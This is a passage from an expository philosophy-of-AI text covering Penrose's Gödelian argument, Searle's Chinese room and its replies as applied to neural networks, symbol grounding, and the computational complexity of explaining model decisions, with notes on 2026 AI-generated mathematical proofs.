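Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and stated it more carefully in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He worked with programs directly. Suppose that mathematicians use some procedure A to establish that programs run forever. Given the number q of a program and an input n, A halts only if program q never halts on n. A is sound, meaning that it never certifies anything false. The argument then has four steps:

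1. Run A only on cases where q and n are the same number. This is a program with a single input, so it has a number of its own, k.
2. Program k on input k is therefore the same computation as A applied to k and k.
3. If that computation halted, A would have certified that it never halts, which is a contradiction. So it never halts.
4. A does not certify this fact, but anyone who knows that A is sound can now see that it is true.

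Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not establish mathematical truth by an algorithm they know to be sound. Penrose (1996), replying to nine reviews of the second book, remarked that none had disputed this conclusion. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts the conclusion but denies that it threatens AI, because if our reasoning is a sound formal system, Gödel's theorem leads us to expect that we can't prove it sound.

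Penrose therefore needed a further argument against the possibility that mathematicians reason by an algorithm that is sound but that they cannot know to be sound. He argued that mathematicians who examined such an algorithm could break it down into axioms and rules of inference. They would find each axiom true and each rule valid, he claimed, since nobody reasons by rules that seem dubious. They would then know that the system was sound.

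Chalmers replies that the algorithm might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually returns "yes" or "no". A theorem by the logician William Craig shows that some set of axioms and rules yields the statements that get a "yes", along with their logical consequences. But the rules might be as complicated as the simulation, with a single "rule of inference" that amounts to running a large connectionist network. Nobody could tell whether such a rule was valid by looking at it.

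This is the one point in the debate where a rule-based system seems worse placed than a learned one, because people can read its axioms. But Penrose's argument requires certainty that the axioms are sound, and reading them does not provide it, even when they are short and clear. Gottlob Frege built his logic on a handful of axioms that he had considered for years, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

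### Whether we can trust our own reasoning

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect F. In Chalmers's simplified version, a mathematician reasons:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption that F captures my reasoning.
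3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true.
4. F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I have just established it, using nothing except my own reasoning and the assumption in F′. So F does not capture my reasoning after all.

The mathematician doesn't have to identify F first, because the argument works for any F that someone might propose.

Chalmers objects to the second step. Drawing on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he argues that certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction, whether or not the thinker is a computer. For any thinker that knows arithmetic and can reason about which sentences it accepts, Gödel's method yields a sentence D that is equivalent to "I do not accept D". The thinker can work out that accepting D would commit it to a contradiction. If it is certain that it never accepts contradictions, it concludes that it does not accept D. But that conclusion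 is D itself, so it has accepted D and contradicted itself. Chalmers infers that Penrose rejected the wrong assumption. The thinker should give up its certainty that it is sound, and has no reason to deny that it is a formal system.

Penrose replied that self-trust is harmless if it covers a restricted class of statements. He imagined a being that, unlike any program, gives the right verdict on every statement that a program never halts. This being may privately reflect that all its verdicts are correct. Its version of D would be "I never assert D". No program can list the being's verdicts, so this D is not a statement about whether a program halts, and the being never has to give a verdict on it.

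The reply refutes the claim that self-trust is contradictory for every thinker, but it does not show that mathematicians resemble the imaginary being. For a program, D is a non-halting statement, because a second program can search the first one's outputs for D. A sound program that knows its own code therefore cannot be certain that it is sound. So either mathematicians are not programs, or their confidence in their own methods, however well founded, falls short of absolute certainty.

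The history of mathematics fits the second option at least as well. Besides Frege's axioms, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for about a decade before anyone found the mistake. Penrose answers that such errors are correctable, and that his argument concerns what mathematicians can perceive in principle, with all their errors removed. That idealized reasoning may well be sound, but his argument requires mathematicians to be certain that no errors remain, and a mathematician who still expects to find and correct mistakes does not have that certainty.

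Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, also found technical errors in the book's logic. Penrose accepted the corrections, the most important of which required him to use a different sentence in the argument. Neither he nor his critics treat the errors as decisive.

### Robots that learn

A defender of AI might say that Penrose's arguments suit programs that derive theorems from axioms and miss networks, which nobody programs in that way. Penrose anticipated this. *Shadows of the Mind* discusses robots that become mathematicians through what he calls bottom-up procedures, including artificial neural networks, genetic algorithms, random inputs and simulated environments. He grants that the finished robots might be almost unimaginably complicated. His argument concerns the procedures that produce them, which are far simpler:

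1. The builders know these procedures, here called M, because otherwise they could not build the robots.
2. M is a computation, so running it reveals every non-halting statement that the robots will ever mark as unassailable. Penrose writes a star beside these statements.
3. A program can therefore list all the starred statements, and they determine a formal system.
4. The robots can learn about M. They conclude that if M produced them, this system is sound and its Gödel sentence is true.
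5. That conclusion deserves a star too, but it lies beyond the system that was supposed to contain every starred statement.

The first three steps are correct. A learned system is still computable, because training is a program, and anyone who runs it again with the same data and random numbers gets the same weights. Data from the real world, like data from a simulation, form a finite file that can be included in the program as text.

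The fourth step does not follow. A developer may know every line of a training program and still be unable to tell whether the resulting network ever contradicts itself. The robots would be in the same position. They could collect evidence that their starred statements are reliable, for example by noting that none has failed in a thousand years. Chalmers points out that Gödel's theorem does not prevent a system from learning of its own consistency through outside evidence. But the robots should not star a conclusion based on such evidence, and without the star there is no contradiction.

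Penrose also considers robots that make mistakes. Only finitely many starred statements matter for his argument, so he asks what "conspiracy" could prevent every computational procedure from removing the errors among them. No conspiracy is necessary, because although a list of the right verdicts exists, as it does for output filters on a finite set of texts, the robots would also have to recognise it with certainty.

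### What a program does and what it asserts

Penrose gives the robots a special mark for statements beyond doubt. Actual language models have nothing comparable, and their assertions need not be consistent.

The program that runs a network is a formal procedure, and a formal system can consistently describe each of its steps with sentences such as "on input x, this network outputs y". The sentences in the network's output are a different set, and they may not be consistent. A network may answer "yes" when asked whether a certain theorem is true and "no" when the question is worded differently, even though it computes both answers exactly. If its answers contradict each other, Gödel's theorem, which assumes consistency, does not apply to them, although the program that produced them is formal.

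The same is true of a rule-based system that guesses. Suppose a programmer writes a shortcut, "a number is prime if 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it", and adds ordinary rules for multiplication. The system then asserts that 91 is prime and also that 7 × 13 = 91. It has followed its rules, but its assertions are inconsistent. The property that matters is asserting only what can be derived from consistent axioms, and rule-based and learned systems can each have it or lack it.

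Lucas foresaw this reply. He argued that an inconsistent machine would be a poor model of a mind, because it would assert anything at all, whereas people drop a belief when they notice a contradiction. This holds for a machine that draws every logical consequence of what it accepts, but the system with the shortcut only answers the questions it receives. Nothing leads it from the mistake about 91 to the claim that 2 + 2 = 5.

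Turing made the basic point in a 1947 lecture, long before Lucas wrote. He said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that makes no claim to infallibility. Drew McDermott raised the issue of errors against Penrose in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong* (1995), whose title uses Penrose's mark for the unassailable.

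Fallibility does not make a machine more powerful in any useful sense. An inconsistent system may output its own Gödel sentence, but that gives nobody a reason to believe the sentence. Chalmers also does not rest his objection to Penrose's argument on human error. If the argument failed only because people make errors, part of their mathematical ability would depend on being unsound, and no sound system could match that ability, which he finds implausible.

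*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026), an unrefereed September preprint by an independent researcher, claims that every consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system, including an AI system, fails to derive some theorem about its own limits. It discusses the objection that a language model may not be expressive enough for this result to apply. The proof as written is unreliable because it treats provability as decidable on the ground that a program can list all derivations. Such a search will find a proof if one exists but, as with halting, can never confirm that none does. For a language model, consistency is also a more doubtful assumption than expressiveness, since nobody has shown that any model's answers are free of contradictions.

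### Proofs by a network, checked by rules

Some current systems combine a network that may be wrong with a rule-based program that checks its work. The network writes a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical argument. The checker accepts the proof only if each step follows from Lean's axioms and rules, regardless of whether a person, a network or a random process wrote it.

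OpenAI's October 2026 release contains both checked and unchecked work. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not verified. He expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

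The withdrawals do not show that the manuscripts contradict one another, since a flawed proof can have a true conclusion, but nothing guarantees that the manuscripts are consistent. The model's confidence does not guarantee it either. OpenAI had published attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts found at least five likely to be correct, while one that the company had been confident about turned out to be wrong. Taken as a set of assertions, the unchecked manuscripts are therefore in the position that Turing described, where Gödel's theorem may not apply to them and readers cannot rely on them without checking.

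Gödel's theorem does apply to the results that pass Lean's checker. All of them follow from Lean's axioms, which a program can list and which include far more than basic arithmetic. If those axioms are consistent, no network will produce an accepted proof of their Gödel sentence, however much training it has had. A simple program that submitted every possible text to the checker in order of length would eventually find every theorem the network can find. The network's advantage is speed, since it finds some theorems in hours that would take the simple program longer than the age of the universe.

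Users can extend the checker by adding the axiom that Lean's original axioms are consistent. The new system can then prove the old system's Gödel sentence, but it has a Gödel sentence of its own. A network could propose such an axiom, or a rule could add one automatically. Mathematicians who accept the new axiom need a reason from outside the checker to trust the original axioms, even if they thought of the new one themselves.

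The checker also guarantees only the formal statement it has verified, which may differ from what the paper claims. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen, who helped prove the theorem on networks that no algorithm can train, found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs.

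## The Chinese room argument applied to neural networks

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that people can prove and machines cannot. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle instead granted that a computer might one day converse as well as any person, but argued that it still would not understand what was said. His main target was a program that followed written rules. Philosophers have debated since 1990 whether the argument also applies to neural networks.

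### The thought experiment

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a hamburger burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Most people would say that he did not eat the hamburger, although this is not stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understands the story. Searle did not object to weak AI, which uses computers only as a tool for studying the mind.

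Searle imagines doing a computer program's work himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. He does not know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that he is handing back answers. Eventually the rules become so good that nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand Chinese either.

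The Chinese room is a philosophical argument about meaning, and it does not limit which functions a computer can compute. Searle assumes that the program gives the right answers, but he denies that producing them by following a program is enough for understanding.

### The argument as a list of premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the reasoning in steps:

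1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic. They manipulate symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

The Chinese room supports the third premise because the man in it has all the syntax and none of the semantics. Searle adds that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that caused a mind would need causal powers at least equal to those of a brain. He leaves open whether silicon could have such powers. He also accepts that brains compute and think. He concludes only that running a program does not guarantee understanding, which does not establish that a particular AI system lacks understanding.

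In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), a companion article in the same issue of *Scientific American*, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland object that the third premise is almost the same as the conclusion. The premise therefore begs the question against researchers who think the right manipulation of symbols might produce understanding.

Searle replies that the premise is a logical truth. He defends it by arguing that the same symbols can be interpreted in different ways, and that nothing about the symbols themselves makes one interpretation better than another. If he got bored in the room, he could decide that they stood for chess moves, and someone looking through the window could read them as stock-market predictions.

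The approval rule from the first section has the same ambiguity. "Approve if (A and B) or C" also describes a burglar alarm that sounds if a door sensor and a motion sensor both fire, or if someone presses a panic button. The trained unit with weights 2, 1 and 3 fits both descriptions. A rule with three conditions is easy to reinterpret, but reinterpreting a program that can converse for hours as a chess program would require matching every possible conversation with a sensible game of chess, and Searle does not show that any reasonably simple scheme could do this.

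### Systems, robots and simulated brains

Searle presented the example to AI researchers before he published it, and he answered their most common replies. According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

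That answer assumes that if the man does not understand Chinese, no process inside him does either. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, rejected this assumption in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He compared the man to Mr Hyde and the process to Dr Jekyll, who share one body. McCarthy wrote that everyone agrees Hyde does not understand Chinese, but that Jekyll might if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

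Searle considered a similar idea, in which one subsystem of the man understands English and another understands Chinese. He objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more than that. He also objected that the systems reply would attribute understanding to a stomach, because someone could describe digestion as information processing. Defenders can answer that only certain programs produce understanding and that a stomach does not run one of them. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese leaves open whether the room understands it, but does not establish that the room does.

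The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle answers by putting the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. Searle adds that this reply gives up strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on causal connections with the world as well as on a program.

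The brain-simulator reply comes closest to describing a neural network. In it, a program simulates every neuron firing, in parallel if necessary, in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is listening to a story. Searle answers by having the man in the room operate a system of water pipes with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to open, and Chinese answers come out, but neither he nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle argues that the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states. Searle (1990) compares such a simulation to a computer simulation of a stomach, which cannot digest a pizza.

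Searle's comparison with simulated digestion, which digests nothing, works only if understanding is like digestion and not like arithmetic, since a simulated calculator produces real sums. Searle does not identify which of the brain's causal powers matter for understanding. Churchland and Churchland point out that an artificial mind surely does not need all of them, such as the power to smell bad when rotting. They add that only research can determine which ones it needs.

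### Working through a language model by hand

In a modern version of the experiment, the man's rulebook could be a large language model, written out as short instructions for arithmetic and a very long list of weights. For a model with eight billion weights, he would do about eight billion multiplications to produce each token. At one multiplication a second, without sleep, that would take him about 250 years. Speed makes no difference to Searle's argument, and the Church–Turing thesis gives no reason to think that any network would be impossible to work through in this way.

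Still, the man's rulebook differs from the 1980 one. Schank's script contained information about waiters, bills and tips, so the man could have learned what the stories were about from an English translation of its symbols. He can already read the weights, which are numbers, but he learns nothing from them. Searle holds that whatever meaning a computer's symbols appear to have exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. No programmer had a meaning in mind for each weight of a trained network, so on his view the apparent meaning must come from the users and perhaps from the people who wrote the training text. The man understands as little as before, and Searle would draw the same conclusion.

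### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they argue that his reasoning is faulty. To illustrate this, they imagine a critic in the 1860s arguing against James Clerk Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A man in a dark room waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black. The critic concludes that electromagnetic forces cannot be sufficient for light.

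The critic would have been wrong, because the man moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. The Churchlands think the Chinese room may mislead people in the same way. People know too little about understanding to trust their impression that shuffling symbols obviously doesn't produce it.

Searle replies that the analogy with light fails because electromagnetic waves are physical and have effects, while symbols considered purely as symbols have no physical powers. The hardware that runs a program does have such powers, but strong AI treats the choice of hardware as irrelevant. His objection is fair, but it does not restore the evidence that the Chinese room was supposed to provide. A process may have properties that someone carrying it out one small step at a time cannot see, whether or not those properties depend on physics.

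### The Chinese gym

The Churchlands doubted that rule-based AI would produce a thinking machine, but their reasons were practical. Such programs had become slow at tasks like recognising objects, even on hardware far faster than neurons, and had trouble finding the relevant facts in a large store of knowledge. A brain processes millions of signals at once and spreads information over many connections, so losing a few connections does little harm.

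Artificial networks share these features and turn one pattern of activity into another without applying rules to structured symbols. A network may learn to manipulate symbols, but that is one skill among many rather than its basic way of working. Churchland and Churchland concluded that Searle's argument would not apply to such networks even if it were sound.

Searle gave two arguments that the Chinese room also applies to neural networks. He pointed out that a serial machine, which does one thing at a time, can compute any function that a parallel machine can. If the man in the room is computationally equivalent to a network and does not understand Chinese merely by doing the computations, then the network does not either. Searle also imagined a Chinese gym, a hall full of people who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's units and connections. Together they give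 correct answers in Chinese, though none of them understands it.

The Churchlands found Searle's Chinese gym less convincing than his Chinese room. They argued that no neuron in a brain understands English either, although the whole brain does. A gym that matched the brain would need about 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. If someone could assemble it, they argued, it might be a working brain, though large and slow, and the natural assumption would be that it could think. Searle allowed that a big enough gym might have mental features because of its size and complexity, but said this would have nothing to do with computation. In *The curious case of the Chinese gym*, Copeland (1993) calls both of Searle's arguments against connectionism fallacious.

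### What computing the same function preserves

Two systems can be computationally equivalent in a loose or a strict sense, and each sense leaves some differences open.

| What the two systems share | Example | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same answers | a network and a table that lists all its answers | the steps, the memory needed, the internal representations |
| The same calculation, step by step | a network and a man who works through its arithmetic | speed, whether steps happen at the same time, which physical parts affect one another |
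| The same pattern of cause and effect between parts | a brain and a gym with one person for each connection | material, chemistry, speed |

The mathematical result that Searle cites guarantees only that some serial machine gives the same answers as the network. A serial machine can also follow the network's calculation step by step, as the man with the list of weights does. But the numbers on his paper do not act on one another as neurons do; he reads two of them and writes down a third.

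Searle's inference from the man to the network depends on what understanding requires. Both sides reject the view that giving the right answers is enough, since the man's room would then already qualify. If carrying out the right calculation is enough, any understanding the network has, the man's calculation has too, and the only evidence against understanding is that the man does not notice any. Proponents of the systems reply dispute that evidence. If understanding requires physical parts that affect one another in the right way, a network built in hardware might understand Chinese while the man's calculation does not. Searle's inference would then fail, but he would still be right that a program alone is not enough for understanding.

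The Churchlands can accept that last result, since they do not defend strong AI. They describe an artificial retina and inner ear that Carver Mead built as electronic circuits. These devices respond to real light and sound as they arrive, and the Churchlands contrast them with mere simulations on a small computer. Law (1994) takes a similar position in *Searle, Subsymbolic Functionalism and Synthetic Intelligence*. She thinks Searle's questions are a serious problem for symbolic AI, but that machines might still think if their architecture resembles the physical structure of the brain.

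If physical organisation is what exempts a system from Searle's argument, most current neural networks do not clearly qualify. They run as programs on digital processors, which do many multiplications at once but go through the layers in order and store the weights in ordinary memory. Under this condition, training a program on data does not exempt it.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and returns the next line. It would pass any conversational test within that length, but Block thought it obvious that the machine has no intelligence of its own. Its replies reflect the intelligence of the people who compiled the conversations.

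A lookup table can compute the same function as a neural network without understanding anything. This supports Searle's claim that good behaviour does not prove understanding. It also undermines his inference from the man in the room to neural networks. The table and the network produce their answers in completely different ways, so the table's lack of understanding is no reason to think that the network doesn't understand.

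Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words. Block's table would need about 10⁴⁰³ bits to store a reply of similar length for each, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that converses well must therefore work in some other way. This makes good conversation better evidence of complex internal organisation than Block's example suggests, though it does not show that such organisation amounts to understanding.

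Rule-based systems and neural networks can both contain lookup tables, since rules and hidden units can each store cases one by one. Both can also work out new answers from a small set of reusable steps.

### Representations made of many small parts

Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, argues that the two kinds of system represent things at different levels. In Schank's program, the rules manipulate the same symbol that represents hamburgers. The symbol has no inner structure that matters, so if a programmer replaced it everywhere with "X17", the program would work exactly as before. This makes it hard to see how the symbol itself could contribute any meaning.

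In many networks, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across a large number of units, and a single unit need not represent anything that people have a word for. The program calculates with the values of single units, so it operates below the level at which the network represents things. Chalmers calls this kind of computation subsymbolic. Suppose that a tiny network uses the following patterns:

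| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hamburger | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| sandwich | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| invoice | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

Another unit fires when the last column exceeds 1, so it responds to both foods but not to the invoice. The network treats hamburgers and sandwiches alike because their patterns are similar, without a rule that lists either food. Replacing the hamburger pattern with arbitrary numbers would change the network's behaviour. Unlike "X17", the patterns therefore have a structure that can reflect what they represent.

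This weakens Searle's argument at the step from programs to meaning. The values the program manipulates may be meaningless, as his first premise suggests, while the patterns they form have meaning. But the patterns record only how the network's concepts relate to one another. Nothing in the table connects the first row to actual hamburgers, and a man who calculated the last column would not learn that it had anything to do with food.

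Whether a system computes and represents at the same level also does not depend on whether it was written or learned. In the two-unit approval network, the single unit h represents "A and B", so computation and representation take place at the same level. Conversely, a programmer could write a rule base that describes each food by a long list of features and compares the lists.

### Connecting symbols to the world

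In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how symbols become connected to what they refer to. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, and the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad proposed grounding a basic set of symbols in the ability to recognise things by sight, sound or touch, and building the others from these. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra at first sight.

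*Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets* summarises Harnad's proposal, in which sensors collect data from the world and neural networks sort the data into the categories that symbols name. Harnad thought that such a system would escape the Chinese room argument. The man in the room can do all the work of a program, but he cannot do the work of a camera by following rules about symbols. If he only processes the numbers that a camera sends him, he is just one part of the system, and we cannot infer from his ignorance of Chinese whether the whole system understands it.

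Searle's answer to the robot reply applies here too. A sensor adds a causal connection to the world, but a thermostat also has a causal connection to the temperature of a room, and Searle thinks it absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs about the temperature. Grounding may settle what a symbol refers to without producing any understanding. It does remove the ambiguity between office requests and burglar alarms. If the inputs of the three-condition rule come from a door sensor, a motion sensor and a panic button, both the written rule and the trained unit are about a burglary. Harnad assigned sorting to networks because they can learn categories from examples, but the grounding comes from the connection to the world.

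### The octopus on the cable

Early language models learned only from text. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a model cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the replies that it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself.

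In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, an octopus can handle small talk with an islander. Then the islander reports that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. They argued that the octopus could not help, because it does not know what bears and sticks are and has no earlier exchange to imitate.

Bender and Koller's octopus example has not held up as a prediction about language models. Current models give sensible advice about bears, partly because they were trained on far more text than the octopus had, including many descriptions of bears, sticks and emergencies. Bender and Koller can answer that good advice does not prove understanding, since they, like Searle, think that people readily read meaning into fluent text. But then the bear example is no longer evidence for their case, which depends instead on their definition of meaning.

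Bender and Koller also accepted that some text contains more than words. A collection of computer code, for example, may include tests that state which output a program should give for a certain input. A learner that knew how to interpret those tests could learn something about what the code does. Bender and Koller regarded this as a partial form of grounding, so it is consistent with their claim about pure text, but it shows that real training data can fall outside that claim.

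*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses the term "large language model" broadly enough to cover systems that process images and tool commands, and describes agents that act and adjust to the results. These abilities also put current models outside the direct scope of the octopus argument. Searle's argument still applies to them, because he would treat images and results as more symbols passed into the room.

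### How a vector could refer to something

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that even a model without cameras or a body could refer to things in the world. They drew on philosophical theories of how brain states can be about something, which hold that an internal state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because natural selection favoured pumping. Training could give a network's states functions in a similar way.

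A language model can carry information about the world indirectly, because the people who wrote its training text were in contact with the world. It is harder to establish that the model's internal states have the function of carrying that information, because ordinary training on text rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true. Mollo and Millière therefore emphasise later training in which people rate the model's answers. If the raters favour true answers, this training preserves the internal states that help the model get facts about the world right.

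Raters reward what they believe or like, which may be false, so the function of the model's states might be to track the raters' opinions rather than the facts. This problem is smaller when the reward depends on a result that no rater can influence, such as whether code passes its tests.

On this account, what a system's inputs stand for depends on its history. Suppose random keystrokes produced the weights 2, 1 and 3 and the threshold 2. The resulting unit would behave exactly like the one trained on office decisions, but its inputs would not stand for office conditions, because nothing had selected or designed them to do so. A written rule gets its function from the programmer's purpose and a trained unit gets it from training, so both can refer to the world.

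### One text and two possible worlds

Searle's point about chess has a counterpart for text-trained models. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, describes a language as a one-to-one match between a set of concepts and a set of words. People learn both sets and the match between them, while a language model receives only the words and learns how probable each word is in each context. He then argues as follows:

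1. Some community in a completely different world, perhaps one of intelligent ants, could have as many concepts as we do without sharing any of them.
2. The probabilities of words in the ants' language could be practically the same as in ours.
3. The sounds and spellings of words are arbitrary, so the ants could also use the same words.
4. A model trained on our text would then be the same as one trained on theirs, and nothing in it could settle whether a word refers to our concept or to the ants'.

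Nissani concludes that the model's words have no connection with concepts at all, and therefore no meaning for the model.

The second step is plausible for a very small language. A text in which two words alternate could describe day and night or high and low tide. With more words, the number of relations that must match grows quickly. Words for the sun, sleep, lamps and breakfast all occur in patterns that reflect how those things are related in our world, and the ants would need a different set of things related in all the same ways. Nissani supports the step with the truism "what exists, is possible", but the existence of these probabilities in our language shows only that they are possible for beings with our concepts. He gives no reason to think they are possible for beings who share none of those concepts.

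Even if the ants are possible, Nissani's conclusion does not follow. A model's training data may not determine which world the text came from, but the text still came from one of them. If reference depends on causal history, as Mollo and Millière suppose, a model trained on human text refers to human things. Nissani also assumes that current models lack any internal set of concepts, which is itself in dispute. In the surveys he cites, researchers were split about evenly on whether language models understand.

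His argument is stronger against the view that patterns of words alone determine meaning. On that view, nothing could distinguish the two languages if their patterns really matched. The argument would apply equally to a rule base built entirely from counts of which words occur together.

### What a finite rulebook must contain

Choi argues that the rulebook in the Chinese room must contain a method of calculation. A Chinese speaker can answer questions such as "What is four times thirty-seven?" for numbers of any size, and a finite book cannot list the answers to infinitely many questions. The method will also give correct answers to questions that the book's author never thought of.

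Choi turns this into a definition of knowing. Let N be the number of independent answers a system can give, roughly those that are no easier to work out from one another than from scratch, and let C be the length in bits of a full description of the system. The intelligence density of the system is

log N / C

A system knows a subject if N grows without limit as the questions get larger while C stays the same. Choi estimates that the school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, including the table for single digits. The same description works for numbers of any length if the system has enough scratch paper. A lookup table for pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 10²⁰ entries. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length does not know addition by this definition, because longer numbers require more circuitry.

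A real examiner can ask only finitely many questions of limited length, so in principle a finite table could pass any actual test. Choi's estimate of the size of Block's table is a better reply to this objection than the appeal to infinity, because it implies the table would be too large to exist in our universe.

Choi then equates meaning with choosing and ordering the right operations in any area where answers can be right or wrong. If that is correct, Searle's third premise is false in those areas, because the right syntax is enough for meaning. But Searle allowed the man any program, not just a list of answers, and a man who follows the rules for carrying digits in Chinese numerals need not know that they are numbers. Choi acknowledges that his theory offers a different way to frame the question and does not refute Searle from Searle's own assumptions. The theory also implies that an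 800-bit procedure knows multiplication, whereas Searle thinks that an adding machine understands nothing, so he and Choi are using different ideas of what it takes to know something.

Choi's definition treats rule-based and learned systems alike, since it depends on whether a fixed description covers unlimited cases, not on who or what produced the description. He counts both the handwritten method of multiplication and large language models as knowing their subjects. This may be too generous to language models. If Qiao and colleagues are right that no single finite-precision transformer can handle arithmetic expressions of every length, such a model does not strictly know arithmetic by Choi's definition, though it may come close for every length that people use. The same model could qualify as part of an agent with external memory, just as a person needs paper to multiply long numbers.

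## How hard it is to compute an explanation

People may want reasons for a system's decisions whether or not the system understands them. The approval rule is short enough to serve as its own explanation. A rule base with thousands of clauses or a network with millions of weights is too large for that, so a program has to search for an explanation. The search time depends on the form of the system and the question asked.

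*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses complexity theory to compare how hard it is to compute explanations of single decisions for several kinds of model. Each model takes yes-or-no conditions as inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer.

### Questions about one decision

Suppose a request meets conditions A and B but not C, so the input is 1, 1, 0. The rule "(A and B) or C" approves it. Barceló and colleagues study three main queries, which have the following answers here:

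1. What is the smallest number of conditions that would have to change to reverse the decision? One is enough, since the rule refuses the request without A or without B.
2. What is the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of conditions that guarantees the decision whatever the others are? It consists of A and B. If both hold, C makes no difference, and none of the three conditions guarantees approval by itself.
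3. If only some conditions are fixed, how many ways of completing the input lead to approval? If A holds and the other two are open, there are four completions. The rule refuses 1, 0, 0 and approves the other three.

A program can answer all three queries from a table of every possible input, but the table has 2ⁿ rows for n conditions. That is 8 rows for 3 conditions, about a billion for 30 and about 10³⁰ for 100. The second query takes even longer by brute force, because the program has to try every set of conditions and, for each set, every way of filling in the remaining conditions. There are 3ⁿ such combinations, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ for 30 conditions. A faster method has to use the form of the model.

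Besides P and NP, three complexity classes describe how hard these queries are:

- coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "no" answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. One example is whether a rule base approves every request, since a single refused request proves that it does not.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some easily checked condition holds?" The second query has this form, because it asks for a set of conditions that works for every completion.
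- #P contains the problems of counting the pieces of evidence for a question in NP, such as how many assignments make a formula true.

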